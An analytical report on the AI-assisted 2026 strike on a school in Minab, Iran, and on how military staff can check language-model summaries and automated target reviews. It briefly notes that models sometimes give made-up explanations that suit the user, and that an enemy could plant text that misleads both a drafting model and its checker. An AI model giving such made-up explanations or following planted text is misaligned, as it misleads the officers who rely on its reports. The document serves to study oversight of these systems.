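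The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. By June it was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the decisions therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to CNN in July or to Bloomberg in September. Many other articles repeat those two accounts, so their agreement adds little evidence.

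### How the school got onto the list

Bloomberg's account appears in Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, and Straight Arrow News summarises CNN's. Together they give this sequence:

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school and the base are in one compound | Satellite images |
| By 2016 or 2017 | A barrier and a separate entrance divide them | Satellite images |
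| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible | Satellite image |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the changes in a system not connected to the main database | Bloomberg's officials; CNN also reports a note in a separate tool, without this date |
| Before the war | The site enters Maven as an IRGC facility and becomes a recommended first-day target | Bloomberg's officials |
| Before the war | Staff finalise targets in a hurry, and no civilian-harm specialist reviews the site | Bloomberg's officials |
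| 28 February 2026 | Tomahawks hit the school | Missile fragments; officials in the inquiry |

The satellite images are the strongest evidence, because some are sold commercially and outsiders can check them. The fragments are also strong evidence, because weapons analysts identified them as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The rows based on officials cited by Bloomberg are plausible and consistent with one another, but no published document supports them yet.

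Accounts differ on whether the school was a new building or a former part of the base. NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* reports that the school was built almost a decade ago on land that an IRGC naval unit had occupied. Defense One (2026) reports that the building belonged to the base until it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. If Defense One is right, the building's outline may have looked much the same before and after it became a school.

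The analyst's note did not reach the main database, which kept the old classification. The preliminary inquiry in March found that Central Command (CENTCOM) created the target's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence agency. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) reports this finding, citing the New York Times.

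The New York Times also found that targeting officials had relied on satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Imagery of that age would date from about 2019, but the play markings were already visible from above in 2018. Either the imagery was older than reported, or it did show signs of a school and nobody recognised them.

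Before the war, planners wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The IRGC's navy was high on CENTCOM's list, so the old label probably raised the site's priority as well as keeping it among the possible targets. Air Force Times reports that Claude, a language model embedded in Maven, ranked targets by strategic importance. Any ranking of the school would have started from the same wrong label. But *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.

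In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Officials cited by Bloomberg say that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. People were still supposed to look at each target afterwards. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes the usual practice, in which reviewers go over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours and send any anomaly for a computer comparison of satellite images. The military experts cited by Semafor did not know whether anyone had requested one for Minab.

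### How many people died

Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* reports that Iranian authorities first announced 175 dead, 168 of them schoolgirls, and 95 injured. Iranian state media have also reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, a total of at least 182. According to Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime*, UN experts initially reported at least 165 schoolgirls killed, and later UN statements gave at least 168 deaths in all.

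The local prosecutor later counted 156 dead. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* gives his breakdown, which includes 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers and 7 parents. Amnesty International also reports 156 dead, 120 of them children. The UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, and Bloomberg reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the Iranian broadcaster Press TV was still using a total of 168 in November, now including 123 children.

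The number 168 has appeared as the count of schoolgirls, of children and of all the dead. The prosecutor's figures rule out the first two. The best-supported estimate is about 156 dead, including 120 or slightly more children, because the prosecutor's count is the most detailed and an Iranian official had no obvious reason to understate the toll.

### Who was supposed to notice

The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) and MARS, a newer system that the Pentagon intends as its replacement, both held the older intelligence. According to CNN, the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian target records were out of date and needed review. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this decision directly contributed to the strike on the school. American officials neither confirmed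 nor denied the report.

Officials cited by Bloomberg describe a different lapse, in which some CENTCOM staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed that its software was at fault. According to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS News in October that Bloomberg's reporting was wrong and that "the likely cause is human error", but he also advised waiting for the final investigation.

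Most of these accounts can be true together. Commanders could have set warnings aside while staff further down the chain assumed that Maven would have flagged any problem. Palantir's contract could make the government responsible for data quality while the software's users believed otherwise. Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government does have primary responsibility for the data, and that users often understand a tool differently from the contract. Sankar's "human error" could also include over-reliance, since expecting software to do a job it was not built for is a human error.

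Knowing whether Maven displayed the database's warning about the Minab record would help to divide the blame. If Maven displayed it, the staff's expectation was reasonable and the failure lay with whoever approved the target despite it. If the database held a warning that Maven did not display, Palantir's defence is weaker, because the system lost a warning rather than simply receiving bad data. The warning may also have appeared on so many Iranian records that nobody saw Minab as a special case. CNN's sources imply that the Minab record was among those with a warning, but no public account gives the warning's exact wording or shows who saw it.

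Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. But a program can perform as programmed and still copy an outdated classification onto a map. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he wasn't describing evidence from the inquiry. Even if he is right, the approving officer may have had no sign that the record was doubtful.

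Defense One argues that Maven produced targets faster than people could validate them. Time pressure was certainly a factor, since American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CNN's account suggests that this pressure was partly a choice, because a shorter first-day target list would have left more time to check the records that carried warnings.

### The duty to verify

In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. This is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission's 18-page report is not binding and also covers a strike in Lamerd, where 22 people died. According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission concluded that the United States had failed in its legal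 duty to do "everything feasible to verify" its belief that the Minab site was military, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

The word "feasible" matters because nobody can expect an army to check everything. The satellite evidence supports the mission on this point. An analyst who compared images from 2013 and 2018 would have seen a new barrier and a playground, and the school operated openly. The planners were also choosing a fixed building for a war that their own side would start, so they had more time than the officers on Vincennes or Gettysburg. Whether the failure was worse than negligence depends largely on CNN's claim, since approving a target despite a warning is more serious than approving it without one.

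The Defense Department declined to comment on the UN report. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. President Trump first suggested that Iran had hit the school, and said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a second Bloomberg report. The government had still not publicly accepted responsibility in September. ARY News wrote in March that the Pentagon had done so, but it was describing a leaked preliminary finding.

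In November Iran announced legal action in the United States and four European countries. Amnesty called the strike unlawful and also wants the Iranian authorities to move civilians away from military sites where they can.

### A fresh display of an old fact

Maven's map can change from minute to minute, but fusing new data doesn't update a fact that nobody has checked. Even if the software copied the Minab record from the database on the morning of the strike, the classification was still years old. If a label reading "updated 06:00" gives the time of the copy, an officer may mistake it for the time of the last observation.

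Tracking software handles this problem well for aircraft. When no new detection arrives, the filter increases the track's stated error every second and eventually drops the track. A building's position hardly changes, so its record would not expire on those grounds, even if the building's use had changed.

A database could apply the same idea to use. If a fraction h of sites of a certain type change their use each year, the chance that a record is still right after t years is

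(1 − h)^t

Suppose that 1 per cent of military compounds in towns change their use each year. (This figure and those in the next table are invented.) A record last verified in 2013 would have a 12 per cent chance of being wrong by 2026. Among 1,000 such records, about 120 would be wrong. Adding more data feeds would not correct any of them if all the feeds took the building's use from the same database.

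The first requirement is that every record carry a date of last verification, separate from the date it was last edited or copied. The verification date should change only when somebody has looked at new evidence about what the site is used for, not when an analyst corrects a spelling or refines the coordinates.

With that date, the software can calculate when a record should expire. If the Pentagon decides that a record may have at most a 2 per cent chance of being out of date, the time allowed is

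t = ln(0.98) ÷ ln(1 − h)

| Type of site | Chance of a change in use per year | Record expires after |
|---|---|---|
| Runway at a military airfield | 0.1% | 20 years |
| Military compound in a town | 1% | 2 years |
| Rented office | 10% | 10 weeks |

DIA could estimate the real rates by checking a few hundred randomly chosen old records against new evidence and counting how many were wrong. A limit below 2 per cent would also make sense near housing, where a mistake is likely to kill more people.

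An expired record should stay in the database, since the base at Minab was still a base, but it should not go onto a strike list until an analyst has checked it. According to CNN, the existing systems already had warnings, and commanders proceeded despite them. A lock that keeps unchecked records off the list is harder to ignore than a warning, particularly if an officer has to enter his name and a reason to override it. The override is for targets that cannot wait, such as a launcher about to fire. Urgency is a poor reason to skip the check on a building that planners have had on file for years.

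### Comparing images and finding the lost note

Software can compare two satellite images of a site and mark what has changed. The comparison that Semafor describes happens only after a human reviewer notices an anomaly, and apparently no reviewer noticed one at Minab. Computers are fast enough to run the comparison on every fixed target before the target list goes to a commander.

The software has to compare the newest image with the one an analyst used when classifying the site. At Minab the barrier was in place by 2017, so comparing images from January 2025 and January 2026 might have shown no change and made the record look safe to use. If nobody knows which image the analyst used, the classification has no usable provenance, and an analyst should treat the record as expired.

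Change detection also produces false alarms from shadows, parked vehicles and repairs. Even a real change may be routine, since bases build internal walls, and a building can become a school with no visible change outside. Change detection can show an analyst where to look, but someone still has to find out what the place is for, using maps, local websites, school records or pictures of the site at different times of day. CENTCOM has since added more open-source material of this kind, according to The Yeshiva World.

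The 2019 analyst had apparently already done the hard part. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* names the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. A simple remedy would be for software to search every intelligence system for notes about places within, say, 300 metres of each proposed target and attach them to the target's record. Nobody would have to merge the databases, which may be separate for secrecy. If a note is too secret for the targeting staff, the software could still show them that it exists and whom to ask.

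An analyst's note should not remove a target automatically, because a mistaken one could protect a real missile store. But someone with authority over the record should have to answer the note, and both the objection and the answer should remain visible. The two-store method that Llinas and colleagues describe would preserve the objection in much the same way.

### A review with its own sources

Lawyers and commanders also examine targets, but a lawyer who reads "IRGC facility" in the file is checking whether the law allows a strike on an IRGC facility. Unless he looks at other evidence, his approval is not an independent check on the database.

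The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams could have provided a more independent check. The Biden administration expanded their work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the resulting programme called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analysing risks more deeply before an attack. A team that locates the schools in Minab before looking at the target list can find an error that a review of the list would miss, but only if its map of schools comes from a source other than the targeting database.

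Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. Staffing across several of them fell by about 90 per cent, and CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one, though it later refilled a few posts. The officials cited by Bloomberg say that no team member reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because someone had decided to leave the group out of planning. Such a review was routine but not mandatory.

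Officials told Allam that the old policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the whole year. Bloomberg says it is unclear whether a review would have flagged the problem at Minab. That caution seems right because the public has no record of how often the teams caught this kind of error, although the signs of a school were unusually plain.

The staffing cut meant that checking targets would take much longer. If an independent check takes one hour, ten people could check 1,000 targets in two and a half working weeks, while one person would need about 25 weeks. Checking only old records near civilian buildings would shorten the job considerably.

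Faster software could have freed up the time for this work. Sankar told CBS that tasks which once took 50 people two weeks now take one person four hours. At 40 hours a week, those tasks used to take 4,000 hours of labor. If his figure is right and applies to target lists, the time saved would allow nearly four hours of checking for each of 1,000 targets. To use that time, the military would have had to keep those people and start checking early enough, but it had let most of the specialists go.

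### Palantir's automated re-review

After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, writes that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the new functions "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review may have missed" and had already caught some anomalies. Sankar described them as AI that "double checks more of the work outside the process that we own".

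All of this comes from Palantir, from unnamed people or from officials describing their own reforms, and none of it includes an error rate. "Some anomalies" could mean that two records out of twenty were found to be wrong, or that nineteen were. It could also mean misspelt place names. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that the company has begun to emphasise civilian protection, which gives it a commercial reason to say the checks work.

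A proper test would use records with known answers. Suppose evaluators take 1,000 records, of which 20 are out of date, and the re-review flags 80 per cent of the bad ones and 5 per cent of the good ones:

16 bad records + 49 good records = 65 flags

Analysts would then have 65 records to examine instead of 1,000. Four bad records would still go through, and having passed an automated check, they would look more reliable than before. The public needs to know how many bad records the tool catches, how many it misses and how many good records it falsely flags, even if the Pentagon keeps the locations secret. Evaluators should also compare the tool with a simple rule such as "send back every record over five years old", because if the rule catches as many errors, the Pentagon doesn't need AI for this.

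Minab would be a bad test case unless evaluators took precautions. Since February, thousands of articles have identified the site as a school, so any tool that can search the web or was trained on recent text would find the answer. Evaluators would have to restrict the tool to material from before the strike and test it mostly on sites its designers had never seen.

They should also check what evidence the tool uses. An out-of-date record can have the same wrong label in every field, so a program that reads only the record will find nothing to flag. Recent images may not be enough either. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that in a simplified test by the evaluation company Vals, the worst-performing general-purpose model marked the Minab school as a target in 69 per cent of trials, although the images showed the wall. The article adds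 that the test does not show that any of the models contributed to the strike. Palantir's tool may do much better with more data and a narrower question, but the company has published no evidence that it does.

Results in use would be stronger evidence than a laboratory test. The Pentagon could report how many flags led an analyst to remove a target, and how many errors a separate team found in a random sample of targets that the tool had passed. Civilian deaths would be harder to interpret, because they also depend on where a war takes place and how many strikes there are. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm. The system used there differs from the 2026 re-review, but the finding is a reason to ask for data before accepting the claim that the tool protects civilians.

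The new functions may also encourage the mistake Bloomberg's officials described. Before February, some staff wrongly believed that Maven would flag stale intelligence. Now that Maven is supposed to do this, more staff will believe it does, and they may check less themselves. Training should include the tool's miss rate and examples of bad records it passed.

Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an analyst takes the school off the day's list, the old entry remains in the database until someone at the agency that owns the record changes it. Until then, the next planner who draws up a list from that database will get the school again.

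## Language models that write the situation assessment

Maven shows database records as symbols on a map. Staff increasingly read the same records as prose, because large language models now condense reports into paragraphs. These models are trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage with likely words. A model summarising the Minab record would have called the school an IRGC facility in fluent English.

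### What the models do in Maven

All American combatant commands, the top headquarters for military operations, use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Much less is public about what its language models write. CSIS had access to unpublished Palantir documents, and in October 2026 the BBC spoke to former defence officials and contractors, most of them unnamed.

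| Use of a language model | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Sorting large amounts of intelligence | Several people who spoke to the BBC |
| Compiling one-page briefs that go up the chain of command | One person, who had seen a Palantir demonstration |
| Analysing documents that users upload | Palantir's unpublished documents |
| Answering questions about objects that other software has detected | A Palantir blog post |
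| Answering questions about the enemy and proposing courses of action | A 2023 Palantir demonstration of planned functions |
| Finding patterns over time in thousands of detections | Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at NGA |

The first two rows describe actual use, though the second relies on the account of one person who may know only what Palantir showed him. The next three are the vendor's descriptions of its product. Batir had inside knowledge of the system but described what such models can do, not how often they do it correctly.

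Accounts conflict on whether the models help choose targets. The BBC's sources say staff fed data into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* argues that Claude was an add-on that helped people operate Maven's other parts and did not recommend targets directly. Even a model that recommends no targets influences the choice of target if its summary leaves out a playground.

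It is also unclear which model wrote what, and when. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven had moved off Claude months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources said that the department kept using Claude, including in operations against Iran, until about a week before an official announced in October that it had stopped. In March, the Marine Corps had ruled out Claude for its own use of Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

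Palantir's Shyam Sankar said that replacing Anthropic's AI had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). That is hard to accept without evidence, because Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* had reported in March that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Michael said that Maven's users liked ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster, but neither remark is about accuracy. To measure the effect of the change, the Pentagon would have to run the same reports through the old and new models and count the errors in each set of summaries.

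Staff also use language models outside Maven, on a Pentagon portal called GenAI.mil. One official told Vincent that he doesn't let his team bring him any product they haven't run through AI at least once. In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026), an American Air Force officer, lists other uses that he says laboratories are developing or deploying, such as summarising orders, drafting annexes to plans and writing situation reports.

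### Errors that a tracker does not make

When an officer types a question, the software usually searches a collection of reports and copies the passages that seem most relevant into the model's input. The model then writes an answer a few letters at a time, choosing each piece according to how likely it is to come next. The search can miss a report, and the model can distort the ones it receives. These are invented examples:

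| Error | The reports | The draft |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | "Two vessels left port." | "Two missile boats left port." |
| Omission | "The convoy drove north, then turned back." | "The convoy drove north." |
| Merged events | "Monday: fire at the depot. Wednesday: drone over the airfield." | "A drone set fire to the depot." |
| Lost date | "On 3 March the runway was closed." | "The runway is closed." |
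| Dropped hedge | "The unit may have moved." | "The unit has moved." |
| One report cited as several | One informant, quoted in two later reports | "Three sources agree." |

A tracker's designers can estimate its position error in metres in advance, but there is no such error figure for the phrase "missile boats". Boats that leave a naval port often are missile boats, so the phrase is plausible and a reader is unlikely to question it.

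When a language model merges two events, the error resembles a tracker's mistake of joining two aircraft into one track. An engineer can look up the distance at which the tracker joined them and change the threshold, but a language model has no equivalent setting. Repeated reports are also harder to detect in text than in radar data, because each author rewords the original and gives the new report its own number.

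Headquarters lose more hedges each time they summarise one another's summaries. If each level preserves 90 per cent of the hedges, about 66 per cent remain after four levels (0.9⁴). Human staff officers also drop hedges, so a fair test of a model would compare it with the people it replaces.

When users cannot check a draft against ground truth, they judge it by how well it fits their experience, and Pfaff warns that this can reinforce their biases. An officer who expects an attack will probably question a draft that predicts a withdrawal and accept one that predicts an attack, even if both are equally unsupported.

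### What tests have measured

No public test appears to give an error rate for the summaries or citations that language models produce in Maven. Perry ranks models for military use, but he derives his scores from TrustLLM, a general-purpose set of tests, and chooses the weights himself. He found that existing tests measured transparency and accountability poorly, and proposed a score for how well a model's statements can be traced to their sources. His paper was accepted in May 2025, so it doesn't cover any models from 2026.

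The best measurements come from civilian studies. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, a serious problem with sources in 31 per cent, and a major inaccuracy, such as an invented or outdated detail, in 20 per cent.

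Models also cited sources poorly in medicine. Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues (2025) asked seven models 800 medical questions and compared each statement in the answers with the source cited for it, about 58,000 pairs. Between 50 and 90 per cent of the answers, depending on the model, contained something the sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements were unsupported.

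Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) studied errors similar to the dropped hedge and the lost date. They examined 4,900 summaries that ten models had written of scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than those in the original, such as "the drug is effective" where the researchers had written that it was effective in their patients. The odds of overstatement were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made overstatement more common, so asking for accuracy in the instructions is not a safeguard.

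Models do much better when they only have to summarise a short document. On an earlier test by the software company Vectara, the best models of early 2025 added unsupported material to about 1 per cent of their summaries. In November 2025 Vectara switched to longer and harder documents, and the rate for several leading models then exceeded 10 per cent.

Military summaries could be more or less accurate than these results suggest. The staff can restrict the model to a fixed set of reports, which excludes the least reliable web sources. But the reports contradict one another, use unfamiliar abbreviations and sometimes contain an enemy's lies. Models may also have improved since 2025. A headquarters can estimate how accurate its own summaries are by checking a random sample of their claims, as analysts can with Maven's yellow boxes.

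### Checking four sentences

A staff officer can check an assessment one claim at a time:

1. Split the text into single claims, each of which could be true or false by itself.
2. Find the source of each claim, and follow copies back to the original.
3. Compare the claim with the source's words, including any hedge.
4. Check when somebody made the observation, and whether a later report contradicts it.
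5. Search the reports for anything important that the text leaves out.

Take an invented assessment that a model drafts at 06:00 on 14 May:

*Twelve covered lorries were at the rail yard at 04:10 today. The road bridge south of the town can carry tanks. Three sources confirm that a battalion headquarters has moved into the brewery. The battalion will cross the river within 48 hours.*

The third sentence contains two claims, one about the headquarters and one about the number of sources, so there are five to check.

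| Claim | What the officer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve lorries at the rail yard | A drone photograph from 04:10 | Supported |
| The bridge can carry tanks | A survey from 20 March; on 2 May engineers reported that a flood had closed the bridge to heavy vehicles | Stale |
| A headquarters has moved into the brewery | An informant wrote on 12 May that it "may have moved" | Overstated |
| Three sources confirm it | An allied summary and a daily digest both repeat the informant | One source |
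| The battalion will cross within 48 hours | No report mentions a crossing | Unsupported |

The last step turns up a report that the draft did not use. At 22:00 on 13 May, a patrol saw soldiers at the brewery loading tents and field kitchens onto lorries. The officer rewrites the assessment:

*At 04:10 today a drone photographed twelve covered lorries at the rail yard. One informant said on 12 May that a battalion headquarters may have moved into the brewery, and last night a patrol saw soldiers there loading tents and field kitchens onto lorries. Engineers reported on 2 May that a flood had closed the road bridge to heavy vehicles. No report mentions a river crossing.*

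The unit may be leaving. A commander who acted on the first version might have moved troops to defend the river against it.

The officer would not have found the patrol report by checking only the draft's claims, because no sentence in the draft depended on it. She also has to search by place and date, in this case for everything about the brewery since 12 May. She should also search for evidence for the opposite conclusion, such as signs of a withdrawal.

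She can keep some claims that lack a source. An analyst can legitimately predict a crossing if they label the prediction as a judgement and give reasons. The draft presents its prediction in the same way as the sentence about the lorries, as if somebody had observed it.

Some sentences are too vague to check. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) retells the story of King Croesus, who was told by an oracle that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked the Persians. He attacked, and the empire he destroyed was his own. "The situation remains fluid" has the same defect, because no report could contradict it.

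A supported claim can still be false. The check shows that the draft matches the photograph, but the lorries might be decoys, or the drone's clock might be wrong. Once the officer knows that a claim rests on one photograph, she can look for independent evidence.

The main objection to this method is the time it takes. If a one-page brief contains 25 claims and each takes two minutes to check, the officer needs 50 minutes. But skipping the check is risky. If each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being right and errors are independent, the whole page is right only 28 per cent of the time (0.95²⁵). An officer with ten minutes should check the five claims that would most change the decision if they were false, so the bridge and the crossing come before the number of lorries. Software can shorten the work by showing the source passage and its date beside each sentence.

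### Grading sources and judgements

Intelligence staffs graded claims long before language models existed. NATO forces use a two-part scale, often called the Admiralty code, with a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
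| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean that the staff has no basis for a grade, as with a first report from a new informant, so they are not the worst grades. The source and the report are graded separately because a good source can pass on a false rumour and a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth. Research for the US Army in the 1960s and 1970s found that analysts tended to pair the grades anyway, giving reports from A sources a 1 and reports from B sources a 2.

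If the informant in the example has been right fairly often, his report might be graded C3. Software that counted the allied summary and the daily digest as confirmation would raise it to C1, although nobody had learned anything new. A grade of 1 should therefore require the staff to name the second source and show that it did not get its information from the first.

The second tool grades the analyst's conclusion. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American standard for analysis, ties words of likelihood to ranges:

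| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates confidence from likelihood. Likelihood describes the event, while confidence describes the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement, and an analyst may not put the two in the same sentence. For example, someone about to toss a fair coin can have high confidence that heads has a roughly even chance. In the brewery example, the officer might write: "The headquarters is likely to be leaving the town. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it rests on one patrol's sighting at night."

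A language model will state a confidence level if asked, but that can't replace either tool. A source grade depends on the source's record, which the model doesn't have unless somebody supplies it. The model's confidence figure is generated text, like the rest of the draft. Miao Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that the confidence levels that models stated mostly fell between 80 and 100 per cent, often well above their accuracy. The figure can also refer to the wrong thing. "90 per cent confident" may accurately describe how closely a summary matches its reports, even if those reports all come from one unreliable informant.

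Engineers can test a model's confidence scores against known answers and adjust the scores, as they can with object recognition. An adjusted score would help an officer decide which claims to check first, but it would still have to appear under its own label, beside the source's grade and the analyst's judgement.

### Scope, data and human use

In a paper presented at the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), Probasco and her colleagues give commanders three questions to ask about any AI system that supports decisions.

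The first is whether the system has a well-defined scope. The paper criticises demonstrations in which one "battle buddy" identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes courses of action and sends commands to drones. Nobody can test such a range of tasks thoroughly, and a conversational interface encourages users to try things nobody has tested. A narrower scope might be "summarise today's patrol reports, with a link for every sentence". Testers can check such a summary against the reports. A prediction of the enemy's next move calls for much more scepticism, because people's decisions are harder to predict than a missile's path, and some of the uncertainty would remain however much data the system had.

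The second question is whether the data support the conclusions. The paper warns that some units report their positions badly, while a single sensor can flood the system with data about one area and lead people and computers to give that area too much weight. In a summary of 40 reports, 35 might come from one drone over one valley. The summary would describe the valley in detail, and readers might assume that little was happening elsewhere. A line at the top could show how many independent sources cover each area.

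The third question is how people understand the output. Asking a language model to explain itself may make matters worse, because models sometimes produce made-up reasons that suit the user instead of reporting how they reached an answer. The paper cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. It also recommends wording that shows the evidence. It is safer to write that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same three warning signs than to predict that "there is a 90 per cent chance of an uprising", because the reader can then ask how many cases there were.

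The authors give commanders five pieces of advice:

- Set criteria for when and where staff may use the system, and be ready to withdraw it when conditions change.
- Train operators and make them qualify, with an examination for systems involved in lethal decisions.
- Certify the whole unit repeatedly, and keep logs of how it uses the system and how well that works.
- Appoint an AI safety officer in each unit.
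- Record incidents and harm, and share some of the reports publicly.

Repeated certification looks more important now than it did in 2024. Maven's users switched from one company's model to others within months, and a unit that had learned Claude's usual mistakes would have had to start again with ChatGPT or Grok. Withdrawing a system also has to be practical. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that removing such tools can be painful once they are integrated. A commander therefore needs staff who can still write the summary themselves.

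All five recommendations concern people, as the paper acknowledges, and treat human oversight as the last line of defence. But an operator can't recover a source that the software never recorded, so a commander who follows the advice also has to insist on source links and dates before buying the system. The paper also describes how organisations can undo good procedures. According to reports on Israel's targeting systems, staff first used them as an aid with extensive oversight, but stopped reviewing targets one by one after October 2023.

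### When a second model checks the first

Having a second language model check the first one's claims can save time. Palantir's re-review of target records applies a similar idea to databases.

A language model works best as a checker when the question is narrow. Deciding whether a passage supports a claim is easier than writing a good summary of forty reports, and a program can do it for every claim on the page. Wu and his colleagues used a language model for this step in their medical study, and it agreed with the consensus of a group of doctors 88 per cent of the time. That is good enough to choose which claims a person should look at first, but not to approve them all, since at that rate the checker would disagree with the doctors on about three claims of a 25-claim page.

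In the brewery example, a second model given the draft and the original reports could probably catch the unsupported claim about a crossing and the missing "may have". It might also detect that the three sources were a single informant, if the two later reports named him or quoted him closely. Ordinary software would be better at comparing dates, because it applies the same rule every time.

The second model can't catch an error already in the sources, such as the label on the Minab school, or find a note in a system it can't search. An enemy might also plant text in a document that misleads both models in the same way.

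Models can also share faults of their own, and the missile-warning computers showed how quickly shared faults cancel the benefit of a second check. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four possible answers, two models that picked wrong answers at random would pick the same one a third of the time. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, but the more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

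The Pentagon's move to several suppliers therefore helps less than one might hope, because ChatGPT and Grok could still misread an ambiguous report in the same way. Michael's main argument for the move, that a single supplier might fall behind, is still a good one. The checker's inputs probably matter more than which company built it. It should search the original reports itself, not just receive the passages the first model used. It should not see the first model's explanation, which might bias its judgment, and it should have to look for evidence against each claim.

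A headquarters can test the checker by planting errors. Suppose a staff takes 300 correct claims from old assessments and alters 60 of them, ten for each of the six kinds of error. It might remove a date from one claim and cite a copied report as a second source for another. If the checker found nine of the ten invented details but only three of the ten copied reports, officers would know to trace the sources themselves. The staff should also count how many of the 240 unaltered claims the checker flags.

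## Experiments on how far operators rely on machine advice

Planting errors in a draft shows how many a second model catches, but not how many a tired officer would accept. Psychologists have studied that question mostly with students and volunteers. In a typical experiment, a participant makes a judgement, sees a machine's advice, which is sometimes deliberately wrong, and can then revise the judgement.

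### Measuring good and bad reliance

The simplest measures are how much people say they trust a system and how often they agree with it. Neither separates good reliance from bad, since an operator who accepts all advice, right or wrong, scores 100 per cent on agreement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent experiments, distinguishes trust, reliance and appropriate reliance, and finds clear gaps in how researchers measure them.

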